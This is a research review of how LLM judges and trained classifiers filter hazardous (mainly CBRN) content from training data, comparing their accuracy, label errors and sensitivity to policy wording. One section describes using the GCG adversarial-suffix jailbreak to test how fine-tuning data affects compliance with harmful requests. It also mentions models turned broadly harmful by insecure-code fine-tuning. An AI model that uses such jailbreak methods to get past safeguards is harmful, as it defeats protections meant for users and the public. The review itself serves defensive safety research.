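The closest evidence on web pages covers general harms, not weapons. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a team at Microsoft sorted pages into three classes. "Safe" pages are unrelated to the harm. "Topical" pages discuss it neutrally, as in a news report on violence or an academic study of conspiracy theories. "Toxic" pages promote the harm or help people carry it out.

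To build a test set, Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o with a deliberately inclusive prompt to find about 50,000 possibly relevant pages among a million random web pages. They sampled 491 pages, mostly from these, and two in-house specialists with over five years' experience labelled each page independently. The specialists' agreement (alpha) was 0.77, and they discussed the pages they disagreed on to refine the guidelines.

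The team then wrote a prompt for GPT-4o to do the same job, with worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. These are GPT-4o's scores for finding toxic pages.

| Harm category | Toxic pages in the test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
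| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Toxic in any category | | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The overall F1 is higher than most of the category scores, probably because a toxic page that the judge puts in the wrong category still counts as toxic. Confusing chemical and biological documents would likewise hardly matter in a CBRN filter if the developer removes both. Some category scores are based on very few pages. There are only 12 toxic pages on self-inflicted harm, so each one changes recall by about 8 percentage points.

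Mendu and colleagues attribute the low scores for hate and violence to what they call reporting pages, which describe a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. A weapons judge has to make a similar distinction with a news story about a chemical attack, and it may have similar trouble. The illegal activities category is perhaps the closest to weapons, since its toxic class includes detailed guides to crimes. The judge missed about a quarter of the pages in that class.

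There are two reasons to think these scores are optimistic. The team improved the prompt by testing it on the same collection of labelled pages. GPT-4o also chose most of the candidates, so toxic pages that it didn't recognise as relevant were unlikely to enter the test set, and missing them didn't lower the judge's scores. A fairer test used 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had labelled for a different project. The judge's recall on these was 0.91 and its precision 0.72, for an F1 of 0.80. That's close to the original 0.83, although short texts are an easier format than whole web pages.

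The good results also depended on the model. The same prompt had an F1 of 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model. Its F1 was only 0.06 with a version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, which found just 3% of the toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues expected this because they had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. A developer who uses a published prompt with a different model can't assume that the model will agree with experts as often as the original did.

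### When the judge's labels become the reference

Developers often use a judge's verdicts as the correct answers when they test other filters. Mendu and colleagues trained and tested a small classifier on GPT-4o's labels, so its F1 measures only how well it imitated the judge. It could therefore reach 0.85, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 0.83 against the human specialists. Most of the classifier's false positives were reporting pages, and the team attributes some of these to GPT-4o's prompt, which had trouble with the same kind of page. The F1 of Rathi and Radford's classifier also measures only how well it imitated the judge.

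A judge's labels also affect the measured precision of the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*. Precision fell from 58% to 44% when O'Brien and colleagues added Llama-labelled web documents to the test set, and the published counts explain the whole drop. The list flagged about 16,450 documents in the original test set, of which about 9,590 were hazardous. All 7,664 added documents also counted as flagged, but Llama labelled only 1,027 of them hazardous. The combined total is about 10,615 hazardous documents out of 24,115 flagged, or 44%.

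The difference could come from the documents, since web pages often use scientific terms in passing, whereas the WMDP test set consists largely of research papers and rewritten versions of them. It could also come from Llama's labels, since every hazardous web page that Llama wrongly passed counts as a false alarm for the keyword list.

I think the documents explain most of the drop. The list's precision could have stayed at 58% only if about 4,470 of the added web pages were hazardous and Llama missed more than three-quarters of them. That seems unlikely for a judge whose prompt favours flagging borderline cases. Smaller errors by Llama wouldn't change the result much. The list's true precision would be 48% if Llama had found only half of the hazardous pages, and 42% if half of its 1,027 flags were wrong.

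The judge's errors matter more for estimates of how much hazardous text the web contains. Llama marked 13% of these test pages as hazardous, but experts did not label those pages. The expert-labelled papers in the validation split are only indirect evidence of how Llama judges lecture transcripts or news articles. If Llama missed half of the hazardous pages, the real figure would be 27%, and the estimate of hazardous text across the whole collection would also double.

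### When the human labels are wrong

Experts make mistakes as well, and a judge that disagrees with a label is sometimes right. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model argues that a chatbot's response breaks a written policy, another defends the response, and a third gives the verdict. Suleymanov and colleagues compared the system's verdicts with the human labels in several publicly available safety benchmarks, and found multiple disagreements in which they thought the humans had missed a violation. They suggest that the system could be used to audit benchmarks.

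Label errors are a serious problem when hazards are rare. Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents includes 100 hazardous ones, and experts wrongly label 1% of the harmless documents as hazardous. The reference labels then mark 199 documents as hazardous, 99 of them by mistake. A perfect judge would flag the 100 truly hazardous documents, so its measured recall would be only about 50%.

The evidence for CourtGuard's claim is weaker than this reasoning. The main argument relies on examples that Suleymanov and colleagues selected, all of them chatbot responses that the benchmark had labelled safe. In one, a chatbot recommends cinnamon and raw eggs to help regulate blood sugar in diabetes. Calling this unsafe is reasonable, but the justification also cites an unrelated rule against prompts that bypass safeguards. In another, a chatbot agrees to help write fake news, but the excerpt contains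 none. That response violates the policy only if the policy covers willingness to help as well as harmful content.

The two examples come from JailJudge, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. CourtGuard's best accuracy on its 300 test items was 89%, so it disagreed with the labels on about 33. Two examples aren't enough to tell whether the humans were wrong in most of these cases or only a few. To find out, someone would have to reread all the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from the machine. They would also have to reread some of the agreements, since both verdicts could be wrong.

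A simpler explanation for many of the disagreements is that the humans and the machine were following different rules. CourtGuard applies written policies, including one from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and the people who labelled the older benchmarks may have had other definitions in mind. Suleymanov and colleagues have some evidence for this, because they also used a set of chatbot responses that three annotators had labelled according to the MLCommons policy, with a kappa of 0.786. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, prompted with the same policy, was 92% accurate on that set, against an average of 82% across the older benchmarks. The responses were different too, so the shared rules may not account for all of the improvement.

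O'Brien and colleagues took their expert labels from WMDP, whose definition of hazardous content includes research on viral vectors. If a developer's rubric classifies most gene therapy papers as harmless, a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will still disagree with the expert labels on those papers. The developer has to check that the labels and the rubric define hazardous content the same way before counting disagreements as errors.

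In a separate test, Suleymanov and colleagues asked a legal expert to review CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts in 33 privacy and copyright cases, and the expert agreed in 31 (93.9%). But the expert saw CourtGuard's argument first, just as Godbold and colleagues' second and third evaluators saw the first evaluator's. Agreement is more likely when one judge has read the other's reasoning than when both judge independently.

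### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured how often a current language model agreed with biosecurity or chemistry specialists who had labeled weapons-relevant documents independently. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported F1 scores for their judges, but on artificial documents. There is even less evidence on chemistry. Sharma and colleagues included chemical agents in their keyword list but wrote most of their scoring criteria for pathogens, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered only biology. The judges in these studies were mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may agree with experts more closely, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

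A developer can run a small version of the missing comparison, and the most important documents to check are those the judge passed. For example, Llama labelled 6,637 test pages as 0. If experts read a random 100 of them and found five that were hazardous, that 5% error rate would mean about 330 missed documents across all 6,637 pages, compared with 1,027 flagged. Even if every flag were correct, the judge's recall would be about 76%.

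Finding five hazardous pages in a sample of 100 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%, which would put recall between roughly 58% and 90%. Narrowing that range would take several hundred expert readings, and at least two experts should read each page, since they will sometimes disagree.

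## Why can the best judge on a test set do worse on real training data?

Without expert labels, a developer has to choose between filters using whatever test documents it can make. Anthropic did this in 2025, then trained models on the filtered data and found that the ranking did not hold up. The prompted judge scored best on the test documents, but adding it as a second step after a small trained classifier eliminated the safety benefit the classifier had produced alone.

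### Anthropic's comparison of filters

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of scoring a document for CBRN content, counting two variants of one of them separately.

| Method | How it scores a document | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Learns from labelled harmful and harmless text | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted judge | Applies a written CBRN constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
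| Holdout loss (two variants) | Compares how well a CBRN-specialised model and an ordinary model predict the text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Learns weights for words and word pairs | A very simple classifier |
| Named entities | Measures the density of listed names | None |

To compute holdout loss, the team made a "canary" model that specialised in harmful CBRN text, either by fine-tuning it on such documents or by putting them in its prompt. If the canary predicts a new document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful material. The prompted judge had a second version, whose constitution covered a different aspect of CBRN.

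The team based its artificial test documents on exam questions. For the harmless ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. For the harmful ones, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones) answered CBRN questions from WMDP.

The prompted judge came first with an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. On a balanced set of 500 documents, that would mean roughly 20 mistakes for the judge and 30 for the classifier, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Both scores are also high enough to suggest that the test was easy.

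Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost too much to run on the whole pretraining collection, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They then tried adding the list of named entities and the prompted judge to the classifier.

### What the trained models learned

To compare filters, the team trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The filtered dataset came from a larger initial pool, so that both models saw the same number of documents. The team then tested the models on WMDP and on harmless abilities, and expressed the multiple-choice results relative to no filtering:

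score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

Subtracting 25% removes the accuracy a model would get by guessing. A score of 1 means filtering did not change accuracy, and a score of 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing. A good filter has a low score on WMDP and a score near 1 on everything else.

The fine-tuned classifier worked fairly well on its own. With the threshold at 0.939, it reduced WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. The reduction is modest in absolute terms because the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. The filtered model was 5.8 points above chance, which gives a score of 5.8 ÷ 8.7, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction. They found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general MMLU questions or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, though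 the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

Adding the named entities made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that contained them. Adding the prompted judge was counterproductive, leaving WMDP performance slightly higher than with no filtering at all. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the fine-tuned classifier alone.

### What rare hazards do to a good F1

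One possible reason is that hazardous documents are rare in real training data, which lowers a filter's precision even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents. On a test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, it catches 950 and wrongly flags 20, so its F1 is about 0.96. On a million documents of which 1 in 1,000 is hazardous, it still catches 950 but wrongly flags 19,980, so its precision drops to about 4.5% and its F1 to 0.09.

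A low base rate can also reverse the ranking of two filters. Suppose a second hypothetical filter catches only 89% of hazardous documents but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 89% |
| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.1% |
| F1, balanced test set | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Precision, 1 in 1,000 hazardous | 4.5% | 47% |
| F1, 1 in 1,000 hazardous | 0.09 | 0.62 |

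Filter A scores higher on the balanced set, but filter B is far better on the realistic one. The difference between wrongly flagging 2% and 0.1% of harmless documents barely affects the score on a balanced test, but it determines how much harmless text the developer throws away. To estimate precision on web data, a developer therefore needs a test set with thousands of harmless documents, because a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of them will usually flag none in a sample of a few hundred.

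The base rate doesn't by itself explain Anthropic's result, because it affects precision and not recall. Filter A removes 95% of the hazardous documents however rare they are. Its false alarms could damage a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology, but the model should still have much less weapons knowledge. But in Anthropic's runs, filtering with the judge didn't reduce WMDP performance. The fine-tuned classifier worked on the same collection, where hazardous documents were just as rare.

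The rarity of hazardous documents should also matter less for a judge that runs second. If filter A runs first, about 1 in 22 of the documents it flags are hazardous, compared with 1 in 1,000 before filtering. If a judge with the same error rates then reread the flagged documents, and its mistakes were independent of the filter's, it would flag about 900 hazardous documents and 400 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 4.5% to 69%, while recall would fall from 95% to 90%. The judge would do worse in practice, because documents that fool one filter are likely to be hard for another. Even so, the judge's recall on real documents was probably much lower than its F1 on the synthetic ones would suggest.

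### Synthetic answers and real documents

The first explanation Chen and colleagues suggest is that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. There is good reason to believe this, because every synthetic document answered an exam question, so the hazardous information was presumably the main point of the text. On the web, the same information might be one sentence in the methods section of a long paper, or appear in badly formatted lecture notes.

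The two halves of the test set also came from different exams, so a judge could score well by recognising the topic. The set had no gene therapy reviews or news reports about chemical attacks. One version of a model wrote the hazardous documents and another judged them, and a model may find text in its own style easier to classify. By comparison, the GPT-4o judge that Microsoft's team tested on human-labelled web pages had an F1 of 0.83, but for other kinds of harm.

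However, the fine-tuned classifier processed the same real documents. A mismatch between the test set and the web can explain why both filters did worse than we would expect from their F1 scores, but not why the judge's performance fell more.

Their other suggestion, that harm was too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, might do so. On its own, it doesn't fit the test results, because the same prompt beat the fine-tuned classifier on the synthetic documents. It does fit if those documents contained hardly any borderline cases, so a rough definition was good enough for them but failed on web documents. The two suggestions therefore explain the results better together than separately.

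The judge's rubric may also have covered different content from the benchmark. The pretraining runs measured whether a model could answer WMDP questions, which test knowledge related to weapons knowledge rather than weapons knowledge itself. A judge that followed a CBRN constitution strictly might correctly pass an ordinary virology paper as legitimate research, but that paper could still teach a model several WMDP answers and make the judge look worse on the benchmark. The fine-tuned classifier might have flagged more of these papers because it was less discriminating.

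Chen and colleagues read samples of real documents that had been flagged as harmful and found that they matched what the team wanted to remove. This is evidence about precision. Testing whether the judge passed too many documents would require reading samples of the ones it cleared.

### How the two steps fit together

How the filters were combined could also matter. Chen and colleagues describe the named entities as "parallel flagging" and the combination with the judge as a "2-step classifier". This suggests the judge reread documents the classifier had flagged and cleared some of them, but the exact rule is unconfirmed. The judge probably didn't read everything, since that was too expensive.

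If the judge could only clear documents the classifier had flagged, the combined filter would remove a subset of what the classifier alone removed at the same threshold. Any hazardous document the judge wrongly cleared would go back into the training data, and the judge could not catch any that the classifier had missed. So the combination should reduce hazardous knowledge less than the classifier alone, unless the developer lowers the classifier's threshold to compensate.

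Anthropic's page on its *next generation constitutional classifiers*, which screen conversations with chatbots, describes this compensation. A lightweight classifier reads every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a classifier that is more accurate but uses more compute. Since a flag from the lightweight classifier leads to a second look instead of a refusal, the developer can tolerate more false alarms at that stage. The same applies to training data. A classifier that flags 2% of documents when used alone might flag 10% when a judge will reread them, so the pair could catch more hazardous documents than the classifier would by itself. Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, so poor tuning may not be the whole problem.

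This design explains why the judge could make the filter weaker, but it can't easily explain a WMDP score above that of the unfiltered model. Noise might explain it. If the uncertainty of 0.4 points is a standard error, chance alone could move the relative score by about 0.07 in either direction, and Chen and colleagues describe the increase as slight. The replacement of removed documents might also explain it. Both datasets had the same number of documents, so each document the filter removed was replaced by another from the larger pool. If the judge mainly confirmed documents that taught the model little about WMDP, their replacements could have taught it more.

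The safest reading is that the judge cancelled the classifier's benefit, not that prompted judges make models more dangerous. The evidence is also limited to one experiment with one 2024 model as the judge. To find the cause, Anthropic could have experts read real documents on which the classifier and the judge disagreed. If most of the documents the judge cleared were hazardous, the problem was the prompt or the judge. If most were harmless by the constitution's standards but useful for answering WMDP questions, the benchmark and the rubric were measuring different things.

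### How label errors reach the trained model

A judge's mistakes can also affect a model indirectly, through a classifier trained on the judge's labels. Rathi and Radford studied this in experiments where they tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology. They chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

One study measured the effect of filtering as an equivalent reduction in training computation. For its largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out whole documents left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation. Removing individual tokens instead was equivalent to dividing the computation by more than 7,000.

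Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 128,000 documents for the document filter, roughly three-quarters of them academic papers and one-quarter web pages. Rathi and Radford then fitted a simple classifier on top of a pair of small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. For the token labels, software instead identified patterns of activity inside another language model, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which were about medicine.

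#### Flipping labels at random

To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford took their best token classifier, randomly flipped some of its labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. If its accuracy is *a* and the share of flipped labels is *r*, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

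When *a* is 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%, and flipping 20% raises it to about 27%.

When the error rate was low, even small increases in it made filtering much less effective, but the effect levelled off as the error rate rose further. This is probably because the model learns from the text the filter misses. If a filter misses 1% of medical text, missing another 1% doubles the model's exposure, whereas going from 30% to 31% hardly changes it. So the last few points of accuracy may matter more to a developer than the difference in F1 scores would imply. A filter with 98% recall leaves less than half as much hazardous text in the data as one with 95% recall, but on a balanced test set with few false alarms, their F1 scores would be about 0.99 and 0.97.

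Random flips let through a small sample of documents on every medical topic, but a judge that misreads one clause of its rubric might let through nearly everything on one topic while removing almost everything on the others. Neither an overall error rate nor a benchmark with only a few questions on the missed topic would show this. The experiment is good evidence that labels matter, but we can't use it to predict how much damage a particular judge would do.

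#### Lowering the threshold

Rathi and Radford tested whether a lower threshold can make up for errors by removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. Heavier filtering gave a better trade-off between medical and other abilities as the models got larger. They suggest that aggressive filters remove nearly all of the unwanted text and most of the rest, and that a large enough model can learn its other abilities from what remains. However, heavier filtering also reduced both medical and other abilities.

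Rathi and Radford conclude that low-quality classifiers can still be good filters with enough training compute. But they ran this experiment with their best classifier at different thresholds, so it tests aggressive filtering more than bad classifiers. A poor classifier may give some hazardous documents scores so low that no reasonable threshold would catch them. A developer who trains a classifier on a yes-or-no judge's labels can lower the classifier's threshold, but documents like those the judge wrongly passed are likely to score low.

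#### Learning from weak labels

A trained classifier is sometimes more accurate than the labeller that produced its training labels. If the labeller's mistakes are scattered, the classifier may learn the overall pattern without learning the mistakes. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained a weak labeller on top of a 13-million-parameter model, used it to label new data, and then trained a classifier on those labels using a 224-million-parameter model.

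Rathi and Radford found that classifiers that labelled individual tokens did better than the weak labeller they learned from, while classifiers that labelled whole documents did consistently worse. They don't establish why. One likely reason is that a document provides hundreds of token labels but only one document label, so document classifiers have fewer labels over which to average out mistakes.

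This is a problem for the most common use of a prompted judge, which is to label documents for training a small classifier. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* learned partly from the Llama judge's labels, and this experiment gives little reason to expect that it corrected Llama's errors. The weak labeller in the experiment was a tiny model, however, while a judge is usually far more capable than the classifier it trains. A judge's labels should therefore contain fewer mistakes than the tiny model's, even if the classifier can't correct them.

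Rathi and Radford also trained a token classifier without detailed token labels. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences, gave every token the label of the document or sentence that contained it, and trained the classifier on these labels. It was only slightly worse than one trained on detailed token labels, and models trained on data that it filtered still lost much of their medical ability, though the gap grew with model size. A developer can therefore use a prompted judge's document-level verdicts to train a token-level filter. It is unknown whether this works as well for weapons. Rathi and Radford point out that their labellers were far more capable than the models they trained, and a developer of the most capable models won't have a labeller like that.

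### Text that looks harmful and text that changes the model

All of these filters look for documents that contain a certain kind of knowledge, but the developer wants to remove the text that gives a model a dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that these can differ. Some text may improve an ability without containing the obvious knowledge, and a document on the topic may teach the model nothing. They also recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short French passages inside documents that a judge would not have labeled as French.

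In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared a prompted judge with a method based on how each example would change a model. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on examples of good answers. Fine-tuning can make a model easier to talk into harmful behaviour even when none of the examples looks harmful. They tried to find the examples responsible for this in Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples.

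The judge was Qwen 3 8B, an open-weight model. It scored each example from 0 to 5 with a long rubric that covered profanity, dangerous advice, extremism and other harms. The team removed the worst-scoring 20% and broke ties at random.

The other filter used gradients, the changes that training on each example would make to a model's parameters. Reddy and colleagues computed a compressed gradient for every Tulu 3 example with a small model, using only its last four layers to save time. They did the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from another public dataset, then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were closest in direction to those of the unsafe answers.

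They fine-tuned four models on each version of the data and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | Judge | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
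| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The judge made almost no difference to the three smaller models, while gradient filtering helped all four. The results were similar, with smaller gaps, for an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation, except that the judge did slightly worse than no filtering on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on general knowledge, coding and mathematics mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

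The examples that the gradient method removed often look harmless, such as failed attempts to run code, simple requests for a Python function, and a conversation in which the user says "hi" and the model offers to help. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers might reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but stress that they haven't shown these features cause the damage.

Part of the judge's poor result probably comes from how the team used it. In seven of Tulu 3's subsets, including mathematics, coding and science, the judge's filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples. Random tie-breaking would produce this pattern if most examples scored 0 and the cutoff fell among them. In that case, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and roughly three-quarters of the removed examples were picked at random from text the judge considered completely safe. Reddy and colleagues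 instead take the pattern as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content.

The results for smaller removals fit this interpretation. When the team removed only 5% of the data before fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, the attack succeeded 36.3% of the time with the judge and 35.0% with gradients, which is well within the noise. The judge's best result was 35.0%, at 10% removed. Its results then got worse, and at 40% removed the attack succeeded 43.0% of the time, more often than with no filtering. Gradient filtering kept improving up to 20%. The judge seems to have worked reasonably well on the few examples that looked harmful but provided no information about the rest, while the gradient method ranked all of them.

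This limits how well a judge can assess text by its content, though the problem is probably less severe for weapons knowledge. Willingness to comply is a habit that a model can learn from examples about anything. Specialist knowledge of pathogens has to come from text that contains it, or enough of the surrounding science to infer it, and a judge can look for such text. The hard cases are documents that supply the surrounding science, such as textbook chapters and harmless papers on related organisms.

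Tracing gradients has its own weaknesses as a filter. It needs a collection of bad examples to compare against, which for weapons would itself be hazardous. Its accuracy also depends on the model that computes the gradients. In a separate experiment, Reddy and colleagues studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They tested whether gradients linked the models' harmful answers more strongly to the insecure code than to matching secure code. With the fine-tuned Mistral model, the insecure example scored higher in 86.5% of random pairs, where chance is 50%. With the fine-tuned Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%. With the original models, it was 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen, so the method could barely identify the insecure code before the harmful fine-tuning.

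## How much do wording and repetition change the verdict?

When a developer runs a judge twice and gets different verdicts, there are four possible causes. The rubric's content may have changed, so that it covers more or fewer documents. Its wording or order may have changed while its meaning stayed the same. The documents may differ in surface features that shouldn't matter, such as a disclaimer or a longer way of saying the same thing. Or the judge's verdicts may vary from run to run even with identical input. A good judge's verdicts would be sensitive to changes in the rubric's content and unaffected by the other three.

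Measuring the effect of wording requires knowing how often a judge changes its verdict when the same prompt is run again. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested judges that read records of what AI agents did and decided whether the agents had followed a safety policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini changed between about 7% and 9% of its verdicts when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning, and 6.8% when exactly the same prompt was run again, so rewording accounted for very little of the instability.

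### Rubric content

Suppose a developer writes three rubrics. The narrow one covers technical detail that a reader could use directly to make a weapon. The middle one covers specialist knowledge close to weapons knowledge, whether or not the text gives instructions. The broad one covers any text related to CBRN weapons or their agents and materials. The table shows invented but plausible verdicts on ten types of document.

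| Document type | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocol for a dangerous pathogen | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Specialist review of how that pathogen causes disease | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Gene therapy paper on viral vectors | Pass | Unclear | Pass |
| Technical history of a state weapons programme | Unclear | Unclear | Flag |
| Undergraduate lecture on nuclear fission | Pass | Pass | Unclear |
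| Trial of a vaccine against the same pathogen | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Hospital guidance on radiation exposure | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| News report of a chemical attack | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Commentary on an arms-control treaty | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Spy novel about a stolen warhead | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| **Flagged if unclear cases pass** | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| **Flagged if unclear cases count as hazardous** | 2 | 4 | 9 |

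The rule for unclear cases doubles the number of flagged types under the narrow and middle rubrics but barely changes it under the broad one, which leaves few cases unclear. The *Deep Ignorance* prompt labels borderline texts as hazardous, so it has the most effect where the definition is specific enough to leave difficult cases.

The broad rubric also doesn't flag the gene therapy paper, because the paper mentions no weapon or dangerous agent, but the middle rubric might. A looser rubric may therefore miss documents that a more technical one would catch. Counting document types understates the difference between the rubrics, because the web has far more news reports and novels than specialist reviews.

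Weng and colleagues' results suggest that judges respond to changes in a policy's wording. They gave each judge a strict policy and a lenient one that covered the same risks in softer wording, such as "should avoid" in place of "must not". Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Across the five judges, 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, the correct direction for a more lenient policy. These rates are probably higher than a typical collection would produce, because the team deliberately chose cases that human annotators had found ambiguous for half of its main sample.

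Deleting a rule may change verdicts less reliably than softening one. *LPG* (2026), a study of models that check text against supplied policies, took texts that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the policy, so a judge that relied on the policy should have switched its verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically for this kind of task, switched only 36% of the time. It seems to have learned what unsafe text looks like and kept judging by that after the rule was gone.

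If a developer decides, for example, that gene therapy is acceptable and deletes the rubric clause that covers it, the judge may keep flagging gene therapy papers. Explicitly listing these papers as allowed might work better, and the developer can check by running the old and new rubrics on a few dozen of them.

### Phrasing and order

Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy in three ways that should not affect a verdict. They restructured sentences, replaced words with synonyms, and moved exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning. The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict on identical reruns, and how many percentage points each kind of rewriting added to that rate.

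| Judge | Identical reruns | Restructured sentences | Synonyms | Moved exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +3.5 | +1.1 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +10.4 | +5.8 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four smaller models. A CBRN rubric is likely to need many exceptions, for news, teaching, medicine and public health, so their position is worth testing. The experiment measured whether verdicts changed but not whether they became more accurate, so it can't show which position is better.

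Changing a policy's wording affects verdicts less than changing its content, but the effect is still large enough to matter when hazardous documents are rare. In tests by Weng and colleagues, switching to a lenient policy changed at least 32% of each judge's verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction, while the largest cosmetic effect was about 10 points. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic policy changes "with comparable strength".

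Rewriting had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, beyond the model's run-to-run noise. Stronger models may be less sensitive to phrasing, but one model isn't enough to establish that. How the judges ranked on sensitivity to rewriting also depended on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive under the main policy and the most sensitive under another. A developer therefore has to test stability with its own rubric.

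The order of the rules can also affect accuracy. When *LPG* shuffled the rules in its policies, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B's fell from 75.6% to 72.8% when it answered directly, but stayed at about 77% when it reasoned first. Reasoning may help a small model find the relevant rule wherever it is in the list.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

gpt-oss-safeguard, the model that OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy a developer supplies, is an open-weight version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trained that tool by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts on policy-labelling tasks.

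gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, both built from OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with the models they came from, with Safety Reasoner and with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Two of the tests use public datasets: short texts that OpenAI labelled for a 2022 paper, and ToxicChat, a set of messages that users sent to a chatbot.

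| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 texts | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 43.2% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.79 | 0.76 |

For multi-policy accuracy, the model receives several policies at once and gets credit for a text only if its verdict is right under every one. This makes the score lower than the model's typical accuracy on a single policy. For example, a model that was right 88% of the time on each of six policies, independently, would get all six right only 46% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so the accuracy for a single policy is unknown.

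Training the model to follow policies raised multi-policy accuracy by about 12 to 14 percentage points, but raised F1 on the public datasets by only 0.03 or 0.04. The benefit seems greatest when the judge has to apply several policies at once, as it might for a developer with separate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear policies. OpenAI added no biological data in this training, so gpt-oss-safeguard has to judge a virology paper using whatever biology gpt-oss had already learned.

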